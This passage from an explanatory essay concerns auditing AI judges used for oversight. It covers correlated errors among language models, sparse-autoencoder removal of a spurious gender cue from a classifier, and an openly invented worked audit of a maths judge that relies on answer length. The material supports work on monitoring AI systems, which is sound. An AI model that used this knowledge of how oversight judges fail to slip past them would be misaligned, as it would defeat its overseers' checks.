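Models can also agree because they share a cue. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but their majority vote was right on 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that shared errors are more common among accurate models and among models from the same developer, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable. The developer should therefore use some labels to check randomly chosen answers where the judges agree.

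### Inspecting internal features

When two classifiers give the same output on every available item, a developer can't tell them apart by their outputs but can still examine how each one produces them. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) tries this with short biographies. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. On a balanced set that also included female professors and male nurses, the classifier's output matched gender 87.4% of the time and profession 61.9% of the time.

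The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many separate features that are often easier to interpret. They identified the 67 features that contributed most to the classifier's output on the original training set, then looked at the text that activated each one. They judged 55 features irrelevant to profession, many because they responded to gendered language, and switched off all 55.

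| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Profession accuracy, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After switching off 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After also retraining on the original data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on correct labels for the balanced set | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

They did this without any labelled examples in which gender and profession disagreed, and their classifier did almost as well as one trained on such examples. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) later used the approach on a larger model, Gemma-2-2B, and again improved a biased classifier, this time with a language model judging the features.

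The approach worked partly because gendered words are easy to recognise. Someone inspecting the maths judge could probably recognise a feature that responds to the end of a long text, but would find it much harder to distinguish a feature for valid arguments from one for arguments that look valid to a competent reader, since both respond to the same easy answers. The autoencoders may also miss some of what the model computes, so the judge may rely on length even if an inspection finds no length feature.

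### A worked audit

Suppose the developer has a trained judge, held-out easy answers in two difficulty bands, a large pool of unlabelled hard answers and a budget for about 50 hours of expert labelling. The results below are invented.

| Test | Result | What the developer may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out easy answers | 94% | The judge fits the easy labels, possibly by using length |
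| Calibration in the two easy bands | Of the answers it rates 90% likely to be correct, 97% are correct in the easiest band and 84% in the next | Some relation that the judge uses changes with difficulty, perhaps length or its own reading of the steps |
| Length swap on 300 unlabelled hard answers | 38% of verdicts change | Length affects many verdicts, if a check of the edits finds no broken steps |
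| 200 published hard proofs, half with planted errors | 82% right where length agrees with the label, 42% where it disagrees | Length decides about 40% of verdicts, and the reading is right about 70% of the time |
| Expert labels for 20 hard answers on which a second judge disagrees | The second judge is right on 16 | The second judge is better on answers of this kind |

The length swap resolves the ambiguity in the calibration result, and the published proofs support it with a similar figure from different evidence. With 100 proofs in each group, the margin of error on the 40-point difference is about 12 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The budget covers only 20 expert labels, but if the two judges were equally good on answers where they disagree, the second would be right on 16 or more of the 20 only about 0.6% of the time. Those labels do not estimate either judge's accuracy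 on hard answers in general, because the developer chose answers on which the judges disagreed.

The developer then repeats the length swap and the test on published proofs with the second judge. Only 4% of its verdicts change with length, and it is right on 68% of the proofs where length agrees with the label and 66% where it disagrees. Length therefore has little influence on it, at least for proofs like these. It still gets about a third of them wrong, either because it can't follow the mathematics or because it uses some cue unrelated to length. The developer could look for such a cue among the judge's internal features and test a more capable model on the same proofs to see whether ability was the problem. Until then, the developer has no good reason to trust the second judge's verdict on a hard proof that nobody else has checked.
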